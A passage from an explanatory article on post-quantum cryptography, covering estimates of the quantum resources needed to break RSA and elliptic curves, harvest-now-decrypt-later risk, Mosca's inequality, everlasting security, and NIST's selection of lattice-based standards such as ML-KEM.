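The definitions of a break survived best. The games for encryption and signatures still make sense if the attacker has a quantum computer, although the hash function in them must accept superpositions. Some other definitions were too weak. A commitment scheme is the digital version of a sealed envelope, and the classical definition requires that nobody can open one envelope to show two different values. Ambainis and colleagues constructed a scheme, again relative to an oracle, that meets this definition but lets a quantum attacker open the envelope to any value it chooses, though only once. Unruh later proposed a stronger requirement called "collapsing", under which an attacker who holds a superposition of valid openings must be unable to tell whether somebody has measured it. The 2021 proof by Chiesa and colleagues relies on hash functions with this property.

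Even a guarantee against attackers with unlimited computing power can fail against quantum attackers. The one-time pad's guarantee still holds, but Song notes that quantum attackers have broken other schemes with security proofs against unlimited classical attackers. They did so by using entanglement, a kind of correlation between separate quantum systems that classical physics does not allow. Those proofs put no limit on how much the attacker could compute, but they assumed that the attacker was classical.

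## When could such a machine exist, and why does it matter before then?

Nobody has built a quantum computer that can run Shor's algorithm on a real key. Since 2009, estimates of how many qubits it would need have fallen from billions to tens of thousands, although the lowest estimates depend on hardware that doesn't exist yet. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once such a machine exists, which makes the exact date less important.

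### Physical and logical qubits

The 13 qubits in the example with N = 77 were perfect, but real qubits are noisy. Most of the studies below assume that one operation in a thousand goes wrong, a slightly lower error rate than Google's chips achieved in 2025, according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*. Factoring an RSA-2048 key takes billions of operations, but Londe notes that a machine without error correction can perform only thousands.

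The qubits in an algorithm are therefore *logical qubits*. Each consists of many *physical qubits*, the actual circuits or atoms. The basic idea also works for an ordinary bit. A computer stores the bit three times, as 000 or 111, then checks whether the first copy agrees with the second and whether the second agrees with the third. Together, the checks locate any single flip without revealing the bit's value. If each copy flips with probability 0.001, the stored bit is lost only when at least two copies flip, which happens about three times in a million.

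Error checks on qubits must not reveal the encoded value, because measuring a qubit destroys its superposition. Qubits also suffer phase flips, which reverse the sign of part of the superposition, so a quantum code needs a second set of checks to catch them.

Most estimates use the *surface code*, which arranges physical qubits in a square grid and needs links only between neighbours. A larger grid corrects more errors if the physical error rate is below a threshold of roughly 1%. Above the threshold, extra qubits add more errors than they remove. Google's Willow chip first showed error correction below this threshold in December 2024, as The Quantum Insider's *Q-Day Just Got Closer* recounts.

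Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, noisy qubits, shows how the numbers add up for an attack on RSA-2048:

1. Each run lasts about 12 hours and uses up to 1,600 logical qubits, with a round of error checks every microsecond. Over all the logical qubits together, that makes about 7 × 10¹³ chances for one of them to fail.
2. For a run to have a 93% chance of avoiding every failure, a logical qubit may fail only once in 10¹⁵ rounds.
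3. The surface code reaches that level with 1,352 physical qubits per logical qubit. Idle logical qubits need only 430 each, because a second layer of error correction allows denser storage.
4. The 1,280 idle logical qubits take up 550,400 physical qubits, and the 131 active ones take up 177,112. The workspace for the hardest gates takes another 170,352.

The total is 897,864, which Gidney rounds up to a million to leave some slack. Factoring one key would take an attacker about nine runs, or roughly five days.

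### How the estimates fell

In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) listed earlier estimates alongside their own. In 2009, Van Meter and colleagues estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 6.5 billion physical qubits and 410 days. In 2012, Fowler and colleagues estimated a billion qubits and about a day. Gidney and Ekerå's own estimate was 20 million qubits and eight hours.

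Gidney's 2025 estimate of under a million qubits assumes the same hardware as the 2019 estimate: a flat grid of qubits linked to their neighbours, one error per thousand gates, a microsecond per round of error checks, and ten microseconds for the control system to react. The twentyfold reduction in qubits therefore came entirely from a better algorithm and better error correction.

The algorithmic part builds on a 2024 result by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher. They showed that arithmetic modulo a 2,048-bit number can use a register of fewer than 2,048 logical qubits, although researchers had assumed that 2,048 was the minimum. Their algorithm computes the product modulo many small primes, one at a time, and adds each contribution to a running total that keeps only the leading digits of the answer. In Gidney's version, the primes are 21 bits long and the total is 33 bits. The approximate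 answer still repeats closely enough for the algorithm to find the period.

The method's serious drawback was that it needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates, against about 3 billion in the 2019 attack. (A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and it takes more resources than any other common operation on an error-corrected machine.) Gidney reduced the gate count to 6.5 billion. The rest of the savings came from the denser storage for idle qubits and a more efficient way to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates consume.

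Much of the reduction in qubits between 2019 and 2025 came from letting the attack run longer. Multiplying qubits by days gives about 6 million qubit-days for the 2019 attack and 4.5 million for the 2025 one, so the total fell by only about a quarter. The 2012 estimate was 1.1 billion qubit-days, so most of the gain in efficiency had already happened by 2019. Needing fewer qubits still helps an attacker, because a machine that runs for five days is probably easier to build than one with twenty times as many qubits.

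Gidney saw no way to reduce the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware. In *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) at Iceberg Quantum change those assumptions by replacing the surface code with quantum low-density parity-check codes, which store many logical qubits in one block but need links between distant qubits. With the same error rate and speed as before, they estimate that fewer than 100,000 qubits could factor an RSA-2048 key in about a month. On hardware a thousand times slower, with the same error rate, they would need 9.5 million qubits to do it in a month.

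For elliptic curves, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google, kept the flat grid in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in 18 minutes with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates, or in 23 minutes with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. The best earlier estimate was about 9 million physical qubits.

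Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits to avoid helping attackers. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof that they have a circuit of the stated size for adding points on the curve, the step that takes most of the computation, and that it gives correct answers on nine thousand random inputs. According to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, Scott Aaronson doubted that the secrecy would help for long, because other groups now knew that such a circuit existed. He seems to have been right. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that within seven months there was a public circuit for the same step that used 893 qubits and stayed within Google's limit on gates.

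At the end of March 2026, when Google's estimate came out, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed a very different machine in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. Their company, Oratomic, wants to use single atoms as qubits and move them with laser beams, so that any atom can interact with any other. This suits codes that need long-range links, and the codes in this design use only three or four physical qubits per logical qubit in storage. The machine would be slower, because a round of checks takes a millisecond instead of a microsecond. Breaking a 256-bit curve would take about three years with just under 10,000 atoms, 264 days with about 12,000, and 10 days with 26,000.

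The faster Oratomic designs are also more speculative. Maria Violaris, a physicist at Oxford Quantum Circuits, told Physics World that the smallest design mostly combines features that laboratories have demonstrated separately, while the fast one needs technology that nobody has invented yet. The smallest design would take 120 years to factor an RSA-2048 key.

The smallest machine proposed so far for factoring an RSA-2048 key within days would use 22,593 "cat qubits" and take three days. Londe and colleagues at the company Alice & Bob described it in October 2026. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit that rarely suffers bit flips, so the error-correcting code mainly has to correct phase flips. But the estimate assumes that a cat qubit goes about a hundred years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If bit flips came once an hour, the attack would need about 45,000 qubits.

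| Study | Target | Assumed hardware | Physical qubits | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | flat grid, 1 µs per round | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | the same | under 1 million | under a week |
| Webster and colleagues | RSA-2048 | long-range links, 1 µs | under 100,000 | about a month |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | movable atoms, 1 ms | 102,000 | 97 days |
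| Londe | RSA-2048 | cat qubits, 1 µs | 22,593 | 3.1 days |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | flat grid, 1 µs | under 500,000 | 18 or 23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | movable atoms, 1 ms | about 10,000 | about 3 years |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | movable atoms, 1 ms | 26,000 | 10 days |
| Londe | 256-bit curve | cat qubits, 1 µs | 29,588 | about an hour |

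Only the flat-grid rows describe a scaled-up version of chips that already work. The other designs need fewer qubits, but each qubit has to do more. Babbush and colleagues doubt that this tradeoff is worthwhile for Iceberg and think that half a million simpler qubits may be easier to build. Each Iceberg qubit would need links to ten others, and those links don't all fit in a plane. Iceberg's codes also still lack extensive simulations and an efficient decoder, the ordinary program that uses the checks to work out which errors occurred.

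### What exists today

Willow has 105 physical qubits, about one five-thousandth of what Google's attack on elliptic curves would need. A Caltech laboratory has trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but, as of spring 2026, had not used it to compute. The overview *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (November 2026) reports that current machines have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits.

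Announcements about logical qubits are easy to misread as a sign that such a machine is close. Quantinuum has made 48 logical qubits from the 98 physical qubits of its Helios processor, and Infleqtion has made 30 from 80 atoms. Codes that use so few physical qubits for each logical qubit give little protection against errors. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that Infleqtion's code can detect an error but not correct it. The usual response to an error in such a code is to discard the run and start again. That works for short calculations, but a run with 70 million Toffoli gates would almost never finish.

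*A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a machine with 70 error-corrected logical qubits that did a calculation that would take an ordinary supercomputer years. Google's attack would need about twenty times as many logical qubits, and each would have to survive a far longer computation. Microsoft and the hardware company Qolab have proposed four conditions for calling a logical qubit "scalable", and *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) tests ten studies against them.

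Error rates are a better guide to progress. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Helios achieved a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% in November 2026. If each Toffoli gate in Google's faster attack failed at that rate, a run would contain about 350 errors, and a single error can ruin the run.

Neutral-atom quantum computers are improving too. In June 2026, Atom Computing ran several consecutive rounds of error correction on a neutral-atom machine, and the logical error rate fell as the company added physical qubits (Tech Times, *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip*, 2026). Two months later, Caltech and Oratomic presented codes that fit 195 logical qubits into 975 data qubits. The codes failed only twice in 15 billion operations, but that result comes from simulation (Ivezic, *Mitten Codes*, 2026).

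Microsoft is developing a different kind of qubit. It now estimates that an attack on RSA would take 400,000 to 600,000 of them, down from 16 million. *Кубит Шрёдингера против RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that many physicists doubt that Microsoft's processor works as the company describes, and that DARPA, the US defence research agency, has obtained direct access to the hardware to check.

### Reasons for doubt

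Some sceptics think large quantum computers are impossible. The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued for years that noise will always prevent error correction from working at a useful scale. Willow's result counts against this, because its logical qubits made fewer errors as they grew. But the experiment used only about a hundred physical qubits, and new kinds of noise could still appear in a machine thousands of times larger.

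A more practical objection is that the estimates are too optimistic about components. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) recalculated the cost of breaking RSA-2048 using error rates measured on superconducting chips. The median was 4.6 times the usual figure, and the 90% interval spanned a factor of about forty. The range is so wide because the number of physical qubits per logical qubit rises steeply as the error rate nears the threshold. Gidney's estimate also assumes that every qubit on the grid works. Real chips have defective qubits, and a design that works around them needs more qubits in total, a cost that Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, examines. ("CRQC" stands for "cryptographically relevant quantum computer".)

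These corrections are probably right and would push the date back, but they are small compared with the reductions of the past fifteen years. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* notes that those reductions came from new algorithms and architectures, which its intervals deliberately leave out. Multiplying the 2012 estimate by 4.6 for safety would have moved it further from the current figure.

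Quantum computers have factored only tiny numbers, but this is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks. The algorithm needs long computations without errors, so a machine can remain useless for factoring until its error correction works well, and then improve quickly. Londe argues that even a 128-bit number would be a poor test, because some of the techniques needed for RSA-2048 make no difference at that size. The paper proposes a discrete logarithm modulo a 512-bit prime as a milestone. Ordinary computers can already solve this, but a quantum computer would have to use every part of the full attack, on an estimated 6,656 cat qubits. A public milestone like this would give defenders some warning, though perhaps not much. The Google researchers warn against assuming that progress will be gradual, because they expect it to come from overcoming particular barriers to scaling.

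Forecasts vary widely. In 2024, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani asked 32 experts, in a survey for the Global Risk Institute, how likely it was that a machine able to break RSA-2048 in a day would exist within ten years. The average probability was between 19% and 34%, depending on how one interprets the answers. The survey predates the estimates from 2025 and 2026. Several of Iceberg's hardware partners have projected machines with 100,000 qubits within three to five years, but companies raising money have an incentive to be optimistic. Gidney does not expect a large enough machine by 2030. He still supports retiring vulnerable systems on the US government's proposed schedule, because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

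### Recording now and decrypting later

Anyone who can tap a cable can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, once a quantum computer exists. This attack is usually called *harvest now, decrypt later*. The stored traffic includes the public numbers from which the two sides derived their key, and the attacker can run Shor's algorithm on those numbers to recover the key, even if the two sides have upgraded their encryption since.

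Many websites and messaging apps already use *forward secrecy*, which protects recorded traffic if a key is stolen later, but not against a quantum computer that can break Diffie-Hellman. The two sides choose fresh Diffie-Hellman secrets for each connection and delete them afterwards. A thief who steals the server's long-term key next year can't use it to read this year's traffic, because that key only proved the server's identity and the secrets that produced the encryption key are gone.

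But forward secrecy doesn't stop Shor's algorithm. Each side sent its own gˢ across the network, so the recording contains both values. Deleting s from the server's memory doesn't help, because a quantum computer can calculate s from gˢ. The same applies to the elliptic-curve version.

Forward secrecy does slow the attack, because each connection needs its own calculation. Without it, an attacker who breaks one long-term RSA key could read every connection in which clients encrypted their secrets with that key. At 18 or 23 minutes per key, Google's hypothetical machine could break 60 to 80 connections a day, while the 26,000-atom machine could break about 36 a year. Attackers could save some work by attacking several keys together. The owners of the first machines would still have to choose their targets carefully, and would probably choose an embassy's messages over most people's shopping.

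The extent of harvesting is hard to establish because copying traffic leaves the original untouched. The Quantum Insider states that governments are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose but gives no evidence. The public evidence is indirect. In June 2013 the *Guardian* published the US National Security Agency's (NSA) rules for intercepting communications, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The rules allowed the NSA to keep encrypted messages for as long as they were useful for codebreaking. In January 2014 the *Washington Post* reported, also from Snowden's documents, that the NSA was trying to build a quantum computer for codebreaking as part of a $79.7 million research programme.

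There is also a historical precedent in Venona, the US project to decrypt stored Soviet telegrams. Codebreakers began work in 1943 and were still decrypting messages from the 1940s when the project ended in 1980. They could do this because a manufacturer had printed some pages of the Soviets' one-time pads twice. So intelligence agencies have the authority and the motive to store encrypted traffic, and they have worked on stored messages for decades before. None of this proves that a particular country is storing a particular company's traffic for a future quantum computer, but a user with valuable secrets would be unwise to rely on the lack of proof.

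### Mosca's inequality

Mosca, who co-wrote the expert survey, expressed the problem as an inequality. Let X be the number of years data must stay secret, Y the number needed to replace the vulnerable systems, and Z the number until an attacker has the machine. If X + Y > Z, some data will lose its secrecy too early.

Suppose that a hospital's records must stay secret for 25 years, that replacing its systems will take 5 years and that the machine arrives in 10. Then X + Y is 30, three times Z. Counting from the end of 2026:

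- A record that the hospital sends today should stay secret until 2051, but an attacker can read it in 2036, 15 years too soon.
- A record that it sends in 2031, just before it finishes the replacement, should stay secret until 2056. The attacker can read it 20 years too soon.
- A record from 2011 is just old enough to be safe, because its 25 years end as the machine arrives.

The hospital should therefore have begun replacing its systems in 2006 and finished in 2011, which was impossible because the first US post-quantum standards came out in 2024. If somebody has been recording its records, twenty years of them are exposed, from 2011 to 2031. Those twenty years equal X + Y − Z, so the inequality also gives the size of the loss. Each year the hospital cuts from the replacement protects one year of records, but nothing it does now can protect those from before 2026.

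The hospital's decision hardly depends on whose forecast for quantum computers is right. If the machine takes 20 years instead of 10, the inequality still holds and 10 years of records are exposed. The hospital could wait only if it were confident that the machine is at least 30 years away. For a company that needs to keep its quarterly results secret for a few months, X + Y is only a little over 5 years, so it could reasonably wait to see how the hardware develops.

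The inequality treats Z as a single known date, but Z is uncertain. Even a 10% chance of a machine within ten years may be too high a risk for someone whose life depends on a secret. Z also depends on the user, because governments may not think a person of little interest is worth time on the machine until decades after the first one exists.

### Why signatures are different

A recorded signature contains no secret for an attacker to extract later. Someone who gets a quantum computer in 2036 can compute a signer's secret key and forge new signatures, but cannot go back and alter a software update that a phone checked and installed in 2026. For most signatures X is therefore zero, and it is enough to replace the system before the machine is built.

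One important exception, which Google singles out, is public keys that manufacturers fix in hardware. A car that will accept software signed with one particular key for 20 years can't switch to a new algorithm, so it is at risk if the machine arrives at any time in those 20 years. Contracts and property deeds are another exception, because a forger in 2040 could produce a deed with a 2026 date and a valid signature. Adding a post-quantum signature and timestamp to the genuine document before the machine exists would protect it. Signature keys also tend to last much longer than the keys for individual connections. Google points out that this makes them attractive targets while time on a quantum computer is scarce, since breaking one key would allow any number of forgeries.

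Cryptocurrencies are especially exposed, since whoever can sign for a coin can spend it and no bank can reverse the payment. Scripts from Bitcoin's early years that display their public keys hold more than 1.7 million bitcoins, according to Babbush and colleagues. Many of the coins' owners have died or lost their secret keys. Nobody can move those coins to a safer system, so an attacker with even a slow quantum computer could eventually take them.

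A thief with a fast machine could also steal coins during a payment. Many Bitcoin users reveal their public key only when they spend, and the network then takes ten minutes on average to record the payment. Google's machine could do half of its calculation in advance, because that half depends only on the curve, and finish about nine minutes after receiving the public key. The wait for the network is random, and the chance that it exceeds nine minutes is e⁻⁰·⁹, or about 41%. In those cases, the thief could work out the private key and submit a competing payment before the network recorded the original.

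### Guarantees that outlast the attacker's limits

Switching to post-quantum encryption doesn't stop harvesting. Attackers can also store traffic protected by ML-KEM, the main US post-quantum standard for agreeing keys, and wait for someone to find a better attack on the lattice problem it relies on. Anyone who uses ML-KEM to protect a message that must stay secret for 25 years is predicting that nobody will find such an attack in that time.

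*Everlasting security* is a guarantee that doesn't depend on this prediction. It assumes limits on the attacker's computing power only while the protocol is running. The messages must stay secret even if the attacker has unlimited computing power afterwards. Ordinary public-key encryption can't achieve this, since an attacker with a complete recording of the exchange and unlimited time can find the secret key by search. An everlasting protocol therefore has to stop the attacker from making a complete recording.

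One way is to transmit too much to store. In *Conditionally-Perfect Secrecy and a Provably-Secure Randomized Cipher* (1992), Ueli Maurer proposed a cipher that uses an enormous public stream of random bits. The two users share a short key, which tells them where in the stream to look. In a later version by Aumann, Ding and Rabin (the Rabin of the square-root system), it works roughly like this:

1. A satellite, say, broadcasts the random bits to everyone.
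2. For each bit of the message, the key selects 40 positions in the stream. The users read those 40 bits as they go past and add them modulo 2, which gives one bit of a one-time pad.
3. The sender encrypts the message with the pad.

Suppose the attacker can store only half of the stream. The chance that this half includes all 40 positions is about 2⁻⁴⁰, or one in a trillion. If even one is missing, the sum is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and no amount of later computing can recover the missing bit. Aumann, Ding and Rabin proved that secrecy survives even if the attacker stores summaries of the stream instead of the bits, and even if the attacker learns the key after the broadcast.

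The users still have to share a key in advance, but in 1997 Cachin and Maurer showed how to do without one. Each user stores the bits at a random selection of positions. After the broadcast, they compare their lists of positions to find the ones they share, without revealing the bits. If the stream has 10¹⁶ bits and each user keeps a billion of them, about 100 positions will coincide. The attacker will have some of those bits too, so the users condense them into a shorter key about which the attacker knows almost nothing.

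The weak point is the assumption that the attacker has limited storage. A broadcast at 100 billion bits per second produces about a petabyte in a day, which fits on some fifty 20-terabyte hard drives. A government could easily afford to record all of it. Maurer's theorem is sound, but for ordinary networks that assumption is less plausible than the assumption in 1992 that factoring was hard.

The other way is to transmit something the attacker can't copy. In quantum key distribution, one user sends single photons in randomly chosen quantum states. An eavesdropper who measures the photons disturbs them, which the users can detect by comparing a sample of their results. They then derive a key from the rest. The attacker has to act while the photons are in transit, because afterwards there is no complete recording to attack.

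The users also have to be sure they are talking to each other, and for this they can use ordinary digital signatures. Dominique Unruh analysed this combination in *Everlasting Multi-Party Computation* (2013), assuming that each user has a signature card, a device that signs messages but never reveals its secret key. Even with these cards, users who can exchange only classical messages cannot communicate with everlasting security. With quantum communication they can, and they can also carry out any joint calculation on private inputs with the same security. The signatures have to resist forgery only while the protocol runs, because someone who breaks the signature scheme ten years later cannot impersonate anyone in a conversation that has ended.

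The hardness assumption in Unruh's protocol therefore has to hold for minutes instead of decades, which makes it much safer to rely on. But quantum key distribution needs special optical equipment at both ends. Optical fibre also absorbs photons, so a direct link reaches only a few hundred kilometres. Longer routes usually pass through relay stations that handle the key unencrypted, so users have to trust them.

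## How were the replacements chosen, and how much trust have they earned?

Most people won't install quantum optics to protect their email, so they need public-key systems that run on existing computers and networks and rest on a hardness assumption that Shor's algorithm doesn't break. NIST, the US standards agency, held an open contest to find them. The first standards took almost eight years to produce, and two of the candidates that got furthest turned out to be breakable on ordinary computers.

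### The rules

In December 2016, NIST's *Announcing Request for Nominations for Public-Key Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms* (2016) invited proposals from "any interested party", with a deadline of 30 November 2017. Entrants could submit signature schemes or ways to agree on a key. Most of the key-agreement entries were key-encapsulation mechanisms (the "KEM" in ML-KEM), in which one side encrypts a fresh random key with the other's public key and sends it.

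NIST took its definitions of a break from existing theory. In *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, it asks for general-purpose encryption that is secure in the chosen-ciphertext game against an attacker who can request up to 2⁶⁴ decryptions. In the signature game, the attacker sees signatures on up to 2⁶⁴ messages of its choice and wins by forging a signature on a new message. Entrants did not have to supply a security proof, but NIST said it would consider proofs because they can often rule out common classes of attack or tie a new scheme to a better-studied problem. Damgård defends proofs on roughly the same grounds.

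NIST defined five security categories by comparison with existing ciphers and hash functions. It didn't ask for a precise number of bits of security because nobody knew what quantum computers would cost or which new quantum algorithms people would find. Breaking a category 1 system must take at least as many resources as searching for a 128-bit AES key. Categories 3 and 5 use 192-bit and 256-bit AES keys in the same way, while categories 2 and 4 use the resources needed to find two messages with the same 256-bit or 384-bit hash.

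NIST estimated that searching for a 128-bit key takes 2¹⁴³ gates on an ordinary computer, because there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys and testing each one takes about 2¹⁵ gates. On a quantum computer, the number of gates needed is 2¹⁷⁰ divided by the number the machine can run in sequence, so a machine limited to 2⁶⁴ gates in sequence would need 2¹⁰⁶ in total. A candidate has to meet the threshold under every measure of computing resources that NIST considers relevant.

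*Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization Process* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) reports that NIST received 82 submissions, accepted 69, and published those so that anyone could attack them. NIST cut the field to 26 in January 2019 and to 15 in July 2020. Seven of the 15 relied on lattices, three on error-correcting codes, two on systems of quadratic equations, two on ciphers and hash functions, and one on maps between elliptic curves.

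### Equations with small errors

The lattice scheme that became ML-KEM was called Kyber in the contest. It uses a variant of *learning with errors*, a problem Oded Regev introduced in 2005.

If the secret is (3, 5) and all arithmetic is modulo 17, the row (2, 7) gives 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7. The row (1, 4) gives 3 + 20 = 23, which leaves 6. Anyone who has both rows and both answers can find the secret with school algebra. If the second secret number is t, the first is 6 − 4t by the row (1, 4). Substituting this into the other equation gives 12 − t = 7, so t = 5, and the first number is 6 − 20 = −14, which is 3 modulo 17.

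If each answer gets a small error before it is published, say 1 for the 7 and −1 for the 6, the published answers become 8 and 5. The same algebra then gives (14, 2), which fits both published answers exactly but is far from the secret. Solving equations involves multiplying them and adding them together, which makes the errors grow until they obscure the answer.

An attacker could still break this toy version by trying all 289 possible secrets. With a few more rows, only the right secret would leave a small error in every row. The smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 secret numbers and uses the modulus 3,329, so trying every secret is hopeless.

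Each possible secret produces a list of exact answers. These lists, repeated at intervals of 17 in every direction, form a lattice, which is a regular grid with one dimension per row. The published answers are a point close to the grid, and finding the secret means finding the nearest grid point. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it in hundreds of dimensions, even with a quantum computer. The main attacks look for unusually short steps, or vectors, between grid points. Alagic and colleagues note that the computation these attacks need depends mostly on how hard the short vectors are to find.

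### Encrypting a bit

The secret (3, 5) can serve as a secret key, with some rows and their noisy answers as the public key:

| Row | Exact answer | Published answer |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 7) | 7 | 8 |
| (1, 4) | 6 | 5 |
| (6, 1) | 6 | 6 |
| (5, 11) | 2 | 3 |

Suppose someone wants to send the owner a 1:

1. The sender picks some rows at random, say (2, 7) and (5, 11), and adds them. The sum is (7, 18), or (7, 1) modulo 17. The published answers add up to 11.
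2. To send a 0, the sender would leave the 11 alone. To send a 1, the sender adds 8, about half the modulus, which gives 19, or 2. The ciphertext is the row (7, 1) with the answer 2.
3. The owner uses the secret to calculate the exact answer for (7, 1), which is 26, or 9, and subtracts it from 2. The result is −7, or 10. This is closer to 8 than to 0 or 17, so the bit is 1.

If the sender had sent a 0, the owner would have got 11 − 9 = 2, which is close to 0. The 2 is the sum of the errors in the two rows. Decryption works as long as the errors add up to less than about a quarter of the modulus, so a designer has to keep them small enough for the owner to remove but large enough to confuse attackers. The Kyber team increased the errors in its smallest version during the contest, partly at NIST's suggestion.

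To an eavesdropper, the ciphertext is one more equation about the secret key, which nearly holds if the encrypted bit is 0 and is far off if the bit is 1. Telling these cases apart without the key is as hard as telling noisy answers from random numbers, the form of learning with errors that the security proof assumes to be hard.

This basic scheme fails the chosen-ciphertext game because an attacker can add another 8 to the answer, which flips the bit, and ask for a decryption of the altered ciphertext. Kyber and most of the other candidates prevent this with the Fujisaki-Okamoto transform. The sender derives all the random choices by hashing the message. After decrypting, the receiver repeats the encryption and outputs a random value if the result doesn't match the ciphertext, so the attacker learns nothing useful from altered ciphertexts. The security proof treats the hash function as a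 random oracle. Alagic and colleagues report that Kyber's proof is tight if the attacker makes ordinary queries to the oracle but loose if the attacker can query it in superposition.

### Regev's reduction

Users generate their keys at random, so a cryptosystem needs a problem that is hard for random instances. Many problems that are hard in the worst case are easy for most random inputs. Regev proved that random instances of learning with errors are hard, provided that a certain lattice problem is hard in the worst case. Anyone who could efficiently solve these instances could use a quantum computer to find fairly short vectors in every lattice.

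In outline, the reduction takes an arbitrary lattice and a box that solves learning with errors, and does the following:

1. It generates many long vectors in the lattice, which is easy.
2. It uses them to turn a nearest-point problem in a related lattice, the "dual", into noisy equations. The box solves these.
3. A quantum computer applies this nearest-point solver in superposition and then a Fourier transform, which produces new vectors in the original lattice that are shorter than the old ones.
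4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the vectors are short.

Regev's reduction is an unusually strong kind of theorem because it shows that breaking random keys is at least as hard as solving certain problems on the hardest lattices. Rabin's reduction shows that breaking a key is as hard as factoring that key's N, but leaves open whether some choices of N are easy to factor.

The theorem guarantees much less at the sizes people use. "Fairly short" means within some factor of the shortest possible length, and Alagic and colleagues point out that the factors relevant to practical systems are outside the range where the problem is known to be NP-hard. The reduction is also very loose. Suppose, for illustration, that a reduction loses a factor of n¹⁰. That is still polynomial, but for n = 1,000 it is 10³⁰, or about 2¹⁰⁰. If the lattice problem takes 2¹²⁸ operations to solve, the reduction would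 then guarantee only that breaking the cryptosystem takes at least 2²⁸, which a laptop can do in about a second.

Koblitz, Samajder, Sarkar and Singha analyzed a later version of the reduction, for structured lattices, in *Concrete Analysis of Approximate Ideal-SIVP to Decision Ring-LWE Reduction* (2022). They concluded that it is too loose to give any meaningful guarantee, and that the lattice problem it starts from is probably not hard at the proposed sizes. NIST's evaluators concede much of this. Alagic and colleagues write that the theorems for FrodoKEM, the most cautious of the lattice candidates, do not hold for the parameters it uses, "as is typical".

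The critics are right that Regev's theorem cannot justify a key size. Kyber's designers chose their key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need, as people do for RSA. The theorem is still good evidence that random instances have no weakness that the hardest ones lack, and many failed designs had a weakness of that sort.

### What structure adds

In plain learning with errors, every row is independent. FrodoKEM works this way, and its public key and ciphertext total about 20,000 bytes, compared with about 1,600 bytes for the smallest version of ML-KEM.

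ML-KEM saves this space by generating many rows from one. To get the next row, it moves every number one place to the right and brings the last number to the front with its sign changed. With rows of four numbers, (2, 7, 1, 4) produces (−4, 2, 7, 1), (−1, −4, 2, 7) and (−7, −1, −4, 2). ML-KEM uses blocks of 256 rows, each 256 numbers long, and its smallest version arranges four blocks in a 2 × 2 grid. The full table has 512 × 512 = 262,144 entries, but 1,024 numbers determine them all. The regularity also makes the arithmetic faster, because multiplying by a block amounts to multiplying polynomials, and it lets one ciphertext carry 256 bits.

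Cryptographers call this a structured lattice, and the corresponding problem module learning with errors. The problem has its own worst-case theorem, which Langlois and Stehlé proved in 2012, but the theorem only relates it to the hardest lattices with the same structure. It doesn't rule out that structured lattices are all easier than general ones.

So far, attackers have gained nothing practical from the structure. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, writes that the most practical attacks essentially ignore it, although a quantum algorithm that Anthropic announced in November 2026 exploits it in lattices far larger than those in use. FrodoKEM's more cautious design made it larger and slower, and NIST dropped it in 2022 largely for that reason.

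### What NIST chose

Kyber's closest rivals, NTRU and Saber, also used structured lattices, and NIST wanted only one of the three. Alagic and colleagues were confident in the security of all three but found Kyber's security assumption "marginally more convincing". Kyber was also at or near the top of most speed tests. Patents also mattered because NIST was negotiating with several patent holders at the time, and it said it might switch to NTRU if they had not signed agreements by the end of 2022.

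| Standard | Name in the contest | Purpose | Relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Kyber | agreeing keys | structured lattices | published August 2024 |
| ML-DSA | Dilithium | signatures | structured lattices | published August 2024 |
| SLH-DSA | SPHINCS+ | signatures | hash functions | published August 2024 |
| FN-DSA | Falcon | signatures | structured lattices | in development |
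| not yet published | HQC | agreeing keys | error-correcting codes | selected March 2025 |

NIST chose SPHINCS+, a hash-based signature scheme, in case someone breaks lattice-based cryptography. Such schemes need very little mathematics. To sign one bit, a signer first picks two secret random numbers and publishes the hash of each, then reveals one number to sign a 0 or the other to sign a 1. A forger would have to find an input that produces a published hash. Each pair is good for only one signature, so SPHINCS+ arranges a vast number of one-time and few-time keys in trees of hashes, which lets a single short public key cover 2⁶⁴ signatures. Its signatures are at least 8 kilobytes, compared with about 2.4 for the smallest version of Dilithium.

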